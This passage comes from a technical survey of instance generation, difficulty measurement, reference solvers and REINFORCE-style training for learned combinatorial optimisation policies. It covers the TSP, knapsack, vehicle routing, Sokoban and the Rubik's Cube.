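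Jumanji can generate a new TSP instance with twice as many cities. PuzzleJAX can't generate new, larger levels for most of its games, because people designed those levels one by one. But it can test an agent on rules it has never seen, such as a Sokoban variant in which the player pushes a crate forward by walking away from it.

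## Generating instances and setting their difficulty

A difficulty parameter is a setting of the instance generator that designers raise to get harder instances. Raising it can add elements, such as cities to visit or boxes to push, or it can arrange the same number of elements so that good solutions are harder to find. Designers usually add elements, but this does not reliably make a problem harder.

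### Why size is an unreliable measure

Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, searched for hard instances automatically. An optimisation program generates an instance, a solver solves it, and the program uses the solver's running time to choose the next one. Their best 20-city TSP instances took an exact solver several times longer than the slowest instance they measured from TSPLIB, the standard library of test cases, even though that instance had 229 cities.

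These 20-city instances are still not hard in any absolute sense, since the Held–Karp algorithm from the first section would solve each one in seconds. Fravel and colleagues define hardness as the time a particular solver takes, because any single instance is easy for an algorithm that has stored its answer.

Adding elements can even make a problem easier. In an example that Fravel and colleagues take from the computer scientist David Johnson, the distances in a TSP are random numbers from a fixed range, and the distance from A to B is unrelated to the distance from B to A. With 10 cities and distances between 1 and 1,000, a city may not be close to any other. With 10,000 cities, each city has on average about ten others at distance 1, so there are many very short tours and solvers find them easily. The constraints also get looser as the board grows in the n-queens problem, which asks for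 n queens on an n×n chessboard with none attacking another. This is impossible on boards of size 2 and 3 and possible on every board from size 4 up.

### Where the hard instances are

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor proposed in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991) that hard instances cluster around a critical value of some measurable property of the problem. One of their examples is the question, from the first section, of whether a round trip through N towns can keep to the roads. With few roads the answer is almost always no, and a search establishes this quickly because every attempt fails early. With many roads, so many trips are valid that a search soon finds one. The usual answer changes from no to yes when towns have an average of about ln N + ln ln N roads, or roughly six for 100 towns. Near that point many trips almost work, and a backtracking search spends a long time on them.

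Their TSP experiment varied the spread of the distances while keeping the average at 10. When all distances are equal, every tour is optimal, and when the spread is very large, the solver can ignore all but the few short legs. The solver needed the most computation at intermediate spreads, where many different tours have nearly the same length.

The proposal has held up only in part. Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured that problems with polynomial-time algorithms have no such critical value, except at a fixed size. But random 2-SAT formulas, which have two terms per clause, change abruptly from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at one clause per variable, and a fast algorithm solves all of them. In 1998 Basil Vandegriend and Joseph Culberson found that a better search made random road networks easy to solve even at the critical point. So an abrupt change in the answer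 is a good place to look for hard instances, but it doesn't guarantee them.

The best-known case is 3-SAT, where the change comes at about 4.267 clauses per variable. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) uses this easy-hard-easy pattern to test language models. A generator that samples evenly from the whole range of settings will produce mostly easy instances. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025), which tests models on logic problems written as sentences, calls such a sample a poor test of a system's grasp of logic.

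Every set of cities has a shortest tour, so Gent and Walsh (1996), in *The TSP phase transition*, made the problem a yes-or-no question by asking whether a tour of at most a given length exists. They placed cities at random in a square and ran an exact search on 1,000 instances of each size. Scaled to a square with sides of 100 km, their shortest tours through 24 cities average 416 km, with a standard deviation of 29 km. A search easily finds a tour of at most 600 km and can quickly rule out one of at most 250 km. The median search effort was highest at the length where half the instances had a tour that short.

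An exact solver must find the shortest tour and prove that no shorter one exists. To do this, it has to decide whether a tour of at most a given length exists where that question is hardest, at the optimal length, where the answer is yes, and just below it, where the answer is no. An agent only has to produce a tour, and if its score depends on length, a tour 3% too long still gets most of the credit. The TSP can therefore become much harder for an exact solver without becoming much harder for the agent.

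Averages can also hide large differences in difficulty between instances. Among Gent and Walsh's 24-city instances, the worst cases took orders of magnitude more search than the median, and some instances were very hard even where the typical one was trivial. They reported the same pattern for random formulas in *The satisfiability constraint gap* (1996). Random subsets of 24 US state capitals usually took more search than random points, so the layout of the cities matters as well as their number.

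### Knapsacks of equal size and unequal difficulty

The simplest sensible rule for the knapsack problem is to pack items in order of value per unit of weight, skipping any that don't fit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the items weigh 3, 4, 6 and 7 kg. The table gives them two sets of values, one unrelated to the weights and one in which each value is the weight plus 1.

| Weight | Unrelated value | Value per kg | Correlated value | Value per kg |
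|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3.00 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.00 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 7 | 1.17 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 8 | 1.14 |

The rule packs the 3 kg and 4 kg items in both cases and leaves 3 kg of room. With unrelated values, these items are worth 17, the best possible total. With correlated values, they are worth 9, while the 3 kg and 7 kg items fill the bag and are worth 12. When value closely follows weight, the rule packs the lightest items first, but a good solution depends on filling the bag exactly.

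The correlated case is harder for exact solvers too. A solver can discard an item if no bag containing it could beat the best solution so far, even if the remaining items could be cut into pieces to fill the gap. In the unrelated case, a bag with the 7 kg item is worth at most 10 and one with the 6 kg item at most 13, so the solver drops both immediately. In the correlated case, these limits are 12 and 12.25 and the best solution so far is worth 9, so the solver has to keep searching.

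Pisinger (2005), in *Where are the hard knapsack problems?*, tested five solvers on many such classes, including those he calls "uncorrelated" and "strongly correlated". In the strongly correlated class, an item's value is its weight plus a tenth of the largest allowed weight. The strongest solver, Combo, took at most 5 milliseconds on average for every traditional class, and no more than ten times as long on the hard classes as on the easy ones. He made harder instances by using much larger numbers, which slow down dynamic programmes, or by building in more structure. In one of his new classes, every item is a multiple of one of two basic items. With 50 such items, the solver MT2 failed to finish 100 instances within an hour for two of the three versions, while Combo needed less than a millisecond per instance. With large numbers, some strongly correlated instances became easier for Combo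 as he added items.

Smith-Miles, Christiansen and Muñoz (2020) returned to his question with a method that plots each instance as a point on a map and shows where instances are easy or hard for each algorithm.

Jumanji's default knapsack draws weights and values independently, and Pisinger describes such instances as generally easy. Packing items in order of value per unit weight loses less than the value of the first item that doesn't fit. That value is at most 1, and the best total for 50 items averages about 20, so this rule is usually within 5% of the best packing. An agent that scores 95% here may have learned only this rule.

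### What a learner can exploit

Every generator leaves regularities in its instances, and an agent trained on millions of them will tend to use whatever raises its reward.

**Uniform points.** Most TSP generators place cities uniformly at random in a square, and these instances become more alike as they grow. In Gent and Walsh's data, the standard deviation of the shortest tour's length is 17% of the mean for 6 cities and 6% for 30. For large n, the length approaches 0.7124 √(nA), where n is the number of cities and A is the area. A network can therefore learn the typical distance to the next city, which will mislead it where cities are unevenly spread.

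**Clustered and compressed points.** Bonnet and colleagues also provide generators that gather points around a centre, squeeze them towards a line, or push them away from a chosen point. Tight clusters make the problem easier because a learner can visit each one completely before leaving it. Points squeezed onto a line are easier still, because going out to one end and back through the rest is optimal. *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues, 2025) deliberately introduced such regularity by drawing all training and test instances from one large fixed set of locations. This narrowed the gap between learned solvers and specialised heuristics. A delivery company that serves the same city every day could sensibly exploit this regularity.

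Jumanji's packing generator splits a full container at random and gives the agent the pieces. A perfect packing therefore always exists, so the best possible score is known to be 100% without running a solver. However, the cuts leave pieces with matching sides, which an agent can learn to look for. For example, if the generator cuts a 10×10 floor into 6×10 and 4×10 pieces, and then cuts the 4×10 piece into 4×3 and 4×7, the last two share a side of length 4 and join to make a 4×10 piece that matches the 6×10 one. Real cargo seldom fills a container exactly, so this skill may be of little use elsewhere.

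**Scrambled cubes.** A Rubik's Cube generator starts from the solved cube and makes random turns, so reversing them always solves it. The shortest solution may take fewer turns than the scramble. For example, if the generator picks each turn independently from the 18 possible on a 3×3×3 cube, there is a one in six chance that the second turn uses the same face as the first, and the two then cancel or merge into one. No position needs more than 20 turns to solve, so scrambling far beyond that doesn't make the cube harder. After only a few turns, there are so few possible positions that an agent can memorise them.

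**Graded Sudoku.** The number of blank cells is a poor measure of a Sudoku's difficulty. Many puzzles with 17 clues, the fewest that can determine a 9×9 grid, need only the step used on the small grid in the first section, finding a cell where only one digit fits. A better grading program solves the puzzle with a list of human techniques, from simple to complicated, and records the hardest one it needed. A slightly harder technique uses pairs. If two cells in a row can each hold only 2 or 3, no other cell in that row can hold either. A learner trained on puzzles of one grade may learn just the techniques for that grade. Jumanji draws its puzzles from a fixed database, so a learner could also memorise them.

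Random Sokoban levels are often impossible, so generators work backwards, starting with the boxes on their targets and having the keeper pull them away. In the 3×3 room, the keeper starts below the finished box, steps down and pulls the box to the centre, then steps left, which gives the level from the first section. Jumanji takes its levels from a dataset that researchers at DeepMind published in 2019. To make harder sets, they kept levels that trained networks had failed to solve. This avoids having to define difficulty, but the levels are harder only relative to those networks. Those networks will score badly on the filtered levels by construction, so comparing a newer agent with them on those levels overstates the newer agent's advantage.

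### Jumanji's experiments

In 2023 and 2024, Bonnet and colleagues raised the difficulty of three environments and trained a separate agent at each setting. They kept the same network design for each environment and used A2C, a standard method that trains a policy together with a network that estimates future reward.

| Environment and score | Setting | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Connector, wires connected | 10×10 grid, 2 wires | 98.3% |
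| | 10×10 grid, 10 wires | 88.5% |
| | 12×12 grid, 12 wires | 85.5% |
| | 14×14 grid, 14 wires | 78.5% |
| BinPack, container filled | 10 items | 99.3% |
| | 20 items | 93.4% |
| | 30 items | 87.0% |
| Rubik's Cube, cubes solved | 3×3×3, 3 turns | 98.7% |
| | 3×3×3, 5 turns | 83.8% |
| | 3×3×3, 7 turns | 21.3% |
| | 3×3×3, 9 turns | 0% |
| | 4×4×4, 3 turns | 82.9% |
| | 4×4×4, 5 turns | 0% |

Performance falls at every step, but the reason is not always clear. In Connector, going from 2 wires to 10 on the same grid only makes the board more crowded. The later settings change both the grid and the number of wires, and the share of squares holding a wire's starting point falls from 10% to 7%. In the BinPack setting with 30 items, the agent could see only 50 of up to 60 empty spaces, whereas in the easier settings it could see them all, so some of the drop may come from missing information.

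The Rubik's Cube results don't test planning depth alone, because adding turns to the scramble also increases the number of possible positions and makes the reward harder to reach. There are 3,502 positions within three turns of solved, about 620,000 within five, 109 million within seven and 19 billion within nine. The agents trained for roughly 250 million steps, so the three-turn agent could see every position many times and the nine-turn agent almost none of them. The agents are rewarded only for solving the cube, and an untrained agent has about one chance in 5,800 of undoing three turns directly and one in 600 million of undoing seven.

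Bonnet and colleagues describe the number of scrambling turns as the minimum needed to solve the cube, but the minimum can be lower because some turns cancel or merge. With independent random turns, about 46% of cubes scrambled with seven turns are five or fewer turns from solved. The 21% that the agent solved may therefore include none that need seven turns. The agent solved no cubes scrambled with nine turns, but DeepCubeA, a learned system from 2019, had already solved fully scrambled cubes by combining search with a network trained to estimate the distance to the solution.

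Their other experiment varied the structure of instances instead of the size. They trained one TSP agent on uniform points and another on uniform, clustered, compressed and exploded points, each for 300 million steps. They tested both agents on instances drawn from 102 computer chip layouts, which had between 131 and 744,710 points each. Drawing 50 points from each layout ten times gave 1,020 instances. The agent trained on uniform points averaged a tour length of 6.090, and the one trained on all four kinds averaged 5.815, 4.5% shorter. The two did not differ significantly on uniform points.

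This is decent evidence that variety in training helps and has little downside, but the paper doesn't report the lengths of the shortest possible tours, so we can't tell how close 5.815 is to optimal. The main text gives the training size as 50 cities, while the appendix gives 20 for this experiment. If the appendix is right, the number of cities also changed between training and testing.

### Hard for a solver and hard for a learner

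Later work separates the two causes better. In *MixRoute*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested routing policies on many kinds of generated layout, all with 100 stops. The table shows the TSP results as optimality gaps, or how much longer a policy's tour is than the reference tour from the conventional solver LKH-3.

| Policy | Training layouts | Gap on uniform points | Gap on clusters | Average over nine unfamiliar layouts and uniform |
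|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | Uniform | 0.88% | 3.89% | 1.70% |
| MixRoute | Uniform | 0.54% | 2.12% | 0.87% |
| AMDKD-POMO | Several | 1.02% | 1.12% | 1.05% |

POMO's gap is more than four times as large on clusters as on uniform points. But AMDKD-POMO, which was trained on several kinds of layout, does nearly as well on clusters as on uniform points, so POMO's larger gap is probably mostly due to its training data rather than to clustered instances being harder. MixRoute trains only on uniform points but changes how the network rescales its internal numbers, and it does better on average, although AMDKD-POMO still has the smaller gap on clusters. Adding more generators, as Bonnet and colleagues suggest, is therefore one of at least two remedies that work.

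Solver effort is also only loosely related to how hard an instance is for a language model. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) found that, among instances of the same size, language models do worse on those that simple greedy rules can't solve. This fits the worked example above, since a model that knows the usual rule will get the right answer whenever the rule does.

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested the link more strictly. He built two kinds of unsatisfiable formula with almost the same number of clauses per variable. On the larger formulas, a standard solver ran into up to 51 times as many conflicts on one kind as on the other. He then asked three models, two from Meta and one from Mistral, whether each formula was satisfiable. If formulas that were harder for the solver were also harder for the models, all three should have done better on the kind the solver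 found easier. Two did, by 20 and 17 percentage points, but the third did worse by 32. The pooled difference was 1.7 points, no more than chance would produce. In another set of formulas, he renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which leaves the logic unchanged, and one model's accuracy fell from 100% to under 7%.

None of these models is among the strongest of 2026, and they only had to answer yes or no, which allows for guessing. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a solver's running time measures how hard an instance is for a model. Complexity theory is a somewhat better guide to the difficulty of whole problems. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), twelve models solved an average of 35.4% of NP-complete problems and 63.8% of their counterparts with polynomial-time algorithms. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.4% and 94.4%.

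### What a difficulty parameter needs

Designers should check a difficulty parameter against solver effort, preferably with several solvers that work differently. Fravel and colleagues measure a formula's hardness by the fastest solver's time, so an instance counts as hard only if every solver is slow on it. They also repeat each timing and check the final instances with random seeds they hadn't used in the search, because a solver can be slow on an instance by chance. Pisinger's results show why one solver isn't enough, since MT2 alone would have made some 50-item knapsacks look intractable. Given Verma's findings, designers should also run a simple rule, such as packing by value per weight. If the rule's score doesn't drop as the parameter rises, the instances are not getting harder in a way that requires planning.

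The instances also have to be solvable, or a low score may only mean that the generator produced impossible puzzles. Building each instance backwards from a solution ensures this, but it leaves the regularities described above. Generating instances freely and keeping only those a solver can finish avoids these regularities, but tends to discard the hardest instances because the solver runs out of time on them.

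A difficulty parameter should change one thing at a time. A knapsack generator could fix 50 items, their weights and the weight limit, and gradually tie the items' values more closely to their weights. A Rubik's Cube generator could sort positions by their true distance from solved, which existing programs can compute, instead of by the number of turns used to scramble them. The number of positions would still grow with distance, so to separate planning from memory, a designer would have to hold back some positions from training at every distance and test the agent on those.

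## Scoring solutions against reference solvers

A 16 km tour is only good or bad compared with the shortest tour possible. Researchers therefore report the optimality gap, which is how much worse a solution is than the best known one, as a percentage of the best known one:

gap = 100 × (cost − reference cost) / reference cost.

The best tour of the rectangle is 14 km, so the 16 km tour has a gap of 14.3% and the 18 km tour a gap of 28.6%. In maximisation problems the subtraction is reversed, so a knapsack worth 30 when 40 was possible has a gap of 25%. Most disputes are about the reference value and what a single percentage leaves out.

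### How an exact solver proves optimality

The best reference is a proven optimum. For the TSP it usually comes from Concorde, a free program by David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook. Concorde avoids listing tours by computing lower bounds, which are lengths that no tour can beat. In the rectangle, every city needs two links, and the two shortest links at each city are 3 km and 4 km long. These add up to 28 km over the four cities, but that counts each link twice, once from each end, so no tour can be shorter than 14 km. The tour round the edge is exactly 14 km long, so it is optimal.

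The first bound is usually too low. Suppose six towns form two groups of three, with 1 km between towns in the same group and 10 km between towns in different groups. The same sum gives 6 km, which is the length of two separate triangles rather than a tour. Concorde handles this with a linear programme, a kind of minimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Each possible link gets a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers on each town's links must add up to 2. When the answer is not a tour, Concorde adds a rule that every tour obeys but the answer breaks. Here, the rule requires at least two links between the groups. The minimum rises to 24 km, and since a tour of that length exists, it is optimal.

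Sometimes Concorde finds no more useful rules and the answer still contains half-links. It then picks a link and splits the problem in two, one for tours that use the link and one for tours that don't. It drops either problem as soon as its lower bound reaches the length of the best tour found so far. When no problems are left, that tour is optimal. In 2006 this method solved an instance with 85,900 cities, using about 136 years of processor time.

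### References without a proof

Vehicle routing is much harder to solve exactly. Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo (2021), in *Guidelines for the Computational Testing of Machine Learning approaches*, reported that general-purpose solvers such as Gurobi can solve instances with only about 20 customers, and that the specialised VRPSolver consistently solves instances with up to 200. For larger instances, the reference is normally a heuristic. LKH-3 improves a solution by exchanging several links at a time. HGS (hybrid genetic search) keeps a population of solutions, combines them in pairs and improves the offspring. AILS-II repeatedly disturbs and repairs a single solution.

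The strongest of these three heuristics depends on the instance size. Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge*, ran them and five others on the same hardware. HGS did best on instances with 100 customers and AILS-II on the larger ones. AILS-II found the best solution for 93 of the 100 instances in their new XL set, which have 1,000 to 10,000 customers each. The published HGS code includes a notice that its author designed it for up to 1,000 customers.

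A negative gap indicates a weak reference. In *Neural Cluster First, Route Second* (2026), HGS has a gap of −0.5% with 100 customers and −2.2% with 1,000, apparently because gaps are measured against LKH-3. A policy with a reported gap of 1% at the larger size would be about 3% behind HGS. In tests of size generalisation, a policy's gap can stay the same while its solutions get worse, if the reference gets worse too. Researchers often have to change references as instances grow. *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (2026), for example, uses exact solvers on small instances and omits their results where they run out of time.

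Even a heuristic reference solver can fail. *Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (2026) uses the average of two HGS runs as the reference for each of 540 large routing instances. In 12 of the 1,080 runs, HGS found no valid solution, so the paper used a supplied starting solution instead.

Public libraries collect the best known solutions. CVRPLib, the main library for vehicle routing, accepts improved solutions from anyone after checking them, but its *Updates* (2026) require a citable method for any claim of optimality. For the XL set, the organisers ran each of several published heuristics for about five processor-days per instance. They then invited the public to beat these results, and teams submitted 1,932 improvements in 30 days. Solution costs fell by up to 0.42% on individual instances, so a careful heuristic reference can still be a few tenths of a percent too high.

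Reference solutions are more settled for the older X set, which has 100 instances with 100 to 1,000 customers. Queiroga and colleagues count 61 proven optima in the set and expect the rest to be within 0.01% of optimal. They dated the most recent improvement to June 2021. Two more followed on 22 November 2026, both on an instance with 765 customers, and the second shortened the total distance by one unit to 114,413.

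A solution's gap to the reference value depends on the date of the comparison, because reference values change as better solutions are found. PyVRP's *Benchmarks* (2024) compares each release of the routing package with the best solutions known at the time, so a new release can have a larger gap than the old one without producing worse routes. DIMACS, a research centre at Rutgers University, instead froze the reference values at the start of its competition, according to its *vrptw competition updates* (2022).

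A lower bound can also serve as the reference when nobody knows the optimum. The gap to the bound is never smaller than the gap to the optimum, but it can be much larger. For example, three items of size 6 have a total size of 18, so they need at least two bins of size 10. No two of them fit together, so the best packing uses three bins and has a gap of 50% against the bound.

### Averaging over instances and runs

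Suppose two instances have optimal costs of 10 and 100, and a policy finds solutions costing 11 and 102. The gaps are 10% and 2%, so the mean gap is 6%. Comparing the total costs, 113 and 110, gives a gap of only 2.7%, because the second instance gets ten times the weight. The two figures are nearly equal for instances of one size from one generator, but they can differ widely on a mixed library. Costs in the XL set run from about 31,000 to 4.1 million, so a few instances would dominate the total.

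Most strong heuristics also make random choices, so their results vary between runs. On the first XL instance, the best of 60 HGS runs was 0.23% above the final best known solution, and the average run was 0.35% above it. Accorsi and colleagues recommend comparing averages, typically over 10 or 50 runs, and adding a statistical test on the paired results when two methods are close.

### Time, failures and the primal integral

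A gap means little without the run time, since most heuristics improve if they run for longer. Accorsi and colleagues point out that an exact solver may find an excellent solution early and spend most of its run proving that no better one exists. Comparing a policy's time with the whole run then makes the policy look faster relative to the solver than it is. They suggest also reporting when the exact solver found its final solution.

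The share of instances solved matters because the average gap usually excludes failures. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gap of 14.0% for one policy on the 164 of 228 TSP instances it could handle, and 16.8% for another on all 228. The first average is lower, but it excludes most of the large instances.

The primal integral combines quality and time. Let p(t) be the gap of the best solution found by time t, counted as 100% before there is any solution. Over a time limit T, the primal integral is

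(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ p(t) dt,

although some papers don't divide by T. Lower is better. Suppose that T is 10 seconds and that two solvers each find a first solution after 1 second. Solver A's has a gap of 10%, and at 9 seconds A finds the optimum. Solver B's has a gap of 1%, and B never improves on it. A scores (1 × 100 + 8 × 10 + 1 × 0)/10 = 18%, and B scores (1 × 100 + 9 × 1)/10 = 10.9%. B scores better although its final solution is worse. With a limit of 1,000 seconds the order would reverse, so the time limit is part of the result.

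Berto, Hua and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to the TSP with 50 cities in *RL4CO*, a software library for this field. Sampling tours from the constructive policy POMO scored 0.08, while the improvement policies DACT and NeuOpt scored 2.99 and 2.26. Most of that difference arose because DACT and NeuOpt began with random tours and needed time to repair them. When they started from POMO's tours, they scored 0.08 and 0.04.

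### How comparisons go wrong

Learned policies usually run on graphics processors and conventional solvers on a single thread of an ordinary processor, as in the second section's comparison of a learned method with LKH-3. Accorsi and colleagues ask for a single-threaded time for every method, or at least an estimate of how much the graphics processor helps. They suggest scaling times taken from other papers by a published speed rating, though they call this rough. An hour on an old Core2 Duo then counts as about 16 minutes on their example Xeon processor. *Neural Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms for Solving Vehicle Routing Problems* (2024) describes two alternatives, either running the conventional solver on many threads or measuring the electricity each method uses.

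Copying results from other papers makes the problem worse. *Learning to Segment for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) takes several baselines from papers that used faster graphics processors, and argues that this puts its method at a disadvantage. That may be right for those baselines, but readers can't tell how large the disadvantage is.

Before LKH-3 improves any tour, it calculates which links are worth trying. By default the first phase of this calculation has half as many rounds as there are cities, so on a very large instance a short time limit can expire before the search has properly started. Ba and colleagues capped that phase at 1,000 rounds. On instances with 10,000 to 100,000 cities, the average gap fell from 0.08% to 0.05% and the running time by about a quarter.

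Other settings, such as the number of vehicles, can matter even more. LKH-3 requires a fixed number of vehicles, and Queiroga and colleagues gave it the smallest possible number. Its best solution was 19% worse than AILS-II's on an XL instance with 2,027 customers, but 0.3% worse on another with 1,093. The gap on the first instance is probably larger because the vehicle limit there is very tight, while the other solvers were free to use more vehicles. Queiroga and colleagues present the LKH-3 results on this set only as an indication.

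A learned policy can look stronger than it is when compared with a weak or outdated solver. Many learning papers have used Google's OR-Tools for comparison. Accorsi and colleagues objected that it is far from the best free solver for vehicle routing, citing average gaps on the X set of 4.01% for OR-Tools, 0.19% for a heuristic called SISR and 0.11% for HGS. A policy could beat OR-Tools by 3% and still be clearly worse than the other two. The same concern applies to the 1.6% advantage over OR-Tools that Bi, Cao and colleagues reported, although their problem had many more constraints and the gaps on the X set don't carry over directly.

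Ba and colleagues argue in 2026 that papers on learned solvers still lag in their choice of baselines. For vehicle routing, these papers mostly use LKH-3 and HGS, while recent papers on heuristics no longer treat either as the solver to beat. Ba and colleagues attribute several claims that learned solvers outperform the best heuristics to weak baselines and unfavourable settings. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) still uses an LKH-3 configuration that has been common since 2019. However, HGS remains an excellent baseline for problems with about 100 customers, the size at which many policies are trained and tested. XML, a set of 10,000 varied instances of that size with known optima, is also available, but Queiroga and colleagues say that learning researchers seldom use it, probably out of inertia.

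A conventional solver normally runs with the same settings on every instance. Some learning papers train one network for 100 cities and another for 1,000, then list the results in the same table as a single network tested on both. The separate networks' results measure how well each fits its training distribution, while the single network's results measure generalisation. Ba and colleagues insist on one model for all instances. However, where a method had several published models, they reported the one that did best on the test instances, which slightly favours the learned methods. They also turned off extras such as solving rotated copies of each map, which puts those methods at a disadvantage.

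### The case for learned solvers

Learned policies are usually defended on the grounds that they need less expert design and can solve thousands of instances at once. Accorsi and colleagues accept that such methods aim at versatility, not at beating specialised solvers, but still want the best solvers in the table so that readers can see how far the learned methods fall short. Ba and colleagues add that a learned rule should be compared mainly with a hand-written rule of the same type, such as going to the nearest city. This is a fair way to find out whether learning helps, but a delivery company choosing software needs a comparison with the best solvers.

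*An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (Afifi, 2026) compares the energy used by learned policies and by HGS, counting training as well as solving. Every method had to stay within 5% of the reference, on average and at the 95th percentile. On a workstation, training a policy for 50 customers took 4.62 million joules. Solving then took 6.6 joules per instance, against 40.7 for HGS with a 10-second limit, so the policy made up for its training energy after about 135,000 instances. But HGS with only 10 iterations also met the 5% requirement and used 0.18 joules, and against that baseline the policy never makes up for its training energy. The study covers only two similar networks and problems with 50 and 100 customers, where HGS is at its strongest. Still, it shows that a speed advantage can come entirely from letting the conventional solver run for longer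 than the task requires.

The argument that learned policies save design effort is stronger, although other methods can now save it too. In 2022 Wouter Kool, who helped develop an influential routing policy, said in ORTEC's *EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition* that machine learning researchers often failed to outperform conventional methods. By August 2025 CVRPLib reported that some learned methods had become comparable to conventional ones on ordinary vehicle routing. In the XL challenge that followed, one team found 51 of the 100 final best solutions. *A Three-Tier Cooperative Search Framework with LLM-Evolved Components* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's method as a search program with some parts evolved by a language model. The challenge set no limit on computing, so this result is evidence about solution quality, not speed. The team with the next most,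 27, could not say how much machine time each solution took (Tadumadze, Somov and colleagues, 2026, *Description of TQrouting's Hardware and Runs during the CVRPLib BKS Challenge*).

### Puzzles with a yes-or-no result

For Sudoku and Sokoban the main score is the success rate, the share of instances solved within a limit on steps or time. It needs no reference solver, but it depends on the limit, as the short attempts in PuzzleJAX showed, and on the number of tries. An agent that solves a level 30% of the time on one try has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. Counting the level as solved is legitimate because a program can check which try worked, but ten tries take ten times as much compute.

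For Sokoban or Rubik's Cube, researchers can also compare the number of steps an agent takes with the minimum, which breadth-first search finds on small levels. The minimum for the 3×3 room is two moves, so an agent that solves it in six takes three times as many as necessary. The step count is of little use in Sudoku, because an agent that never erases a digit takes exactly one step per blank cell.

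Step counts usually cover solved instances only, which rewards an agent for failing on the hard ones. For example, suppose a test has ten levels that need 10 moves and ten that need 40. Agent A solves only the short ones, in 11 moves each, and averages 1.1 times the minimum. Agent B also solves the short ones in 11 moves but needs 60 for each long one, and averages 1.3 times the minimum. One fix is to score each level as the minimum divided by the moves taken, with 0 for a failure. A then averages 0.45 and B 0.79.

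## Training policies for routing and packing

Researchers trained nearly the same neural network on the travelling salesman problem for the same number of steps, but the resulting optimality gaps differed almost fivefold. The runs differed mainly in the baseline, the length a sampled tour had to beat to count as good.

### Encoder and decoder

A constructive policy for routing usually has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the whole instance as input and computes a vector for each city, using a transformer like the ones in Jumanji. The decoder then picks the cities one by one. At each step it turns the current state, such as the vehicle's location and remaining load, into another vector and multiplies this by each city's vector to get a score. After masking, these scores determine the probability of choosing each city next. In the attention model, which many later policies copy,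 the encoder does most of the computation but runs only once per instance. The decoder is small, so running it at every step takes little computation.

The probability of a whole tour τ = (a₁, a₂, …, a_T) on an instance x is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(τ | x) = Πₜ p(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

In the rectangle from the first section, an untrained policy that starts at A and chooses at random goes to B with probability 1/3, then to C with probability 1/2, and then has only D left. The tour A, B, C, D therefore has a probability of 1/6. Training raises the probability of good tours, but a tour's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it shrinks quickly as instances grow. A policy that gives the right city a 99% probability whenever more than one city is left produces the best 50-city tour about 62% of the time, and the best 1,000-city tour about once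 in 23,000 attempts. The policy can still do well without finding the best tour, because a tour with a few wrong turns may be only slightly longer.

Ba and colleagues list the pointer network of 2015 as the first neural routing solver. It used a recurrent network, which reads the cities one after another, and it learned by imitating solved tours. In 2016 Irwan Bello and colleagues trained the pointer network by reinforcement learning instead, which removed the need for solved tours. Wouter Kool and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a transformer in 2019, producing the attention model. *POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) kept that network but changed how it is trained and used. Newer policies have overtaken all of these, though they often build on the same design. *SPACE* (2026) handles 110 variants of vehicle routing with one network, and still uses an encoder, a masked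 decoder and POMO's training method.

### The REINFORCE gradient

If R(τ) is the return of tour τ, here minus its length, then the policy's average return J is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all tours. Training repeatedly moves the network's parameters a small step along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest. Because ∇p = p ∇log p,

∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ)],

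where E is the average over tours that the policy samples. A program can therefore estimate the gradient from a few sampled tours without listing the rest. This method is called REINFORCE.

The probability of a tour is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per choice. Every term is multiplied by the same R(τ), so one bad choice among 48 is weighted the same as the 47 good ones. Telling the bad choice from the good ones takes many samples, and gradient estimates from single samples vary a great deal.

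Subtracting a number b, called the baseline, from the return makes the estimates vary less. As long as b does not depend on the sampled tour, it leaves the average unchanged, because Σ p(τ) b ∇log p(τ) = b ∇Σ p(τ) = b ∇1 = 0. The gradient becomes

∇J = E[(R(τ) − b) ∇log p(τ)].

In the rectangle example, the baseline narrows the range of the gradient estimates. With the untrained policy, the estimated gradient for the score of B at the first step is ⅔(R − b) if the sampled tour goes to B first and −⅓(R − b) if it doesn't. Across the six equally likely tours, the estimates range from −10.7 to 6 without a baseline and from −0.7 to 1.3 with b = −16, the policy's average return. The average is 1/3 in both cases, so the score of B rises on average either way, but without the baseline a single estimate can be 32 times as large in magnitude as that average.

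### Four baselines

A good baseline predicts how well the current policy will do on each instance, so that a long tour on a difficult map doesn't count as a failure. The four methods below make this prediction in different ways.

**A learned critic.** A2C, which Bonnet and colleagues used in Jumanji, takes b from its second network, the critic.

Kool and colleagues set the baseline b to the result of a greedy rollout, in which a frozen copy of the best policy so far solves the same instance by always taking its most probable action. *From Comparison to Selection* (2026) still trains its vehicle routing policy this way and updates the copy periodically.

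POMO samples one tour from each of N starting cities and subtracts the average return from each tour's return. If the four starts in the rectangle give tours of 14, 16, 14 and 18 km, the average is 15.5 km, and the tours' advantages are +1.5, −0.5, +1.5 and −2.5. The average includes each tour's own return, but this only multiplies the expected gradient by (N − 1)/N.

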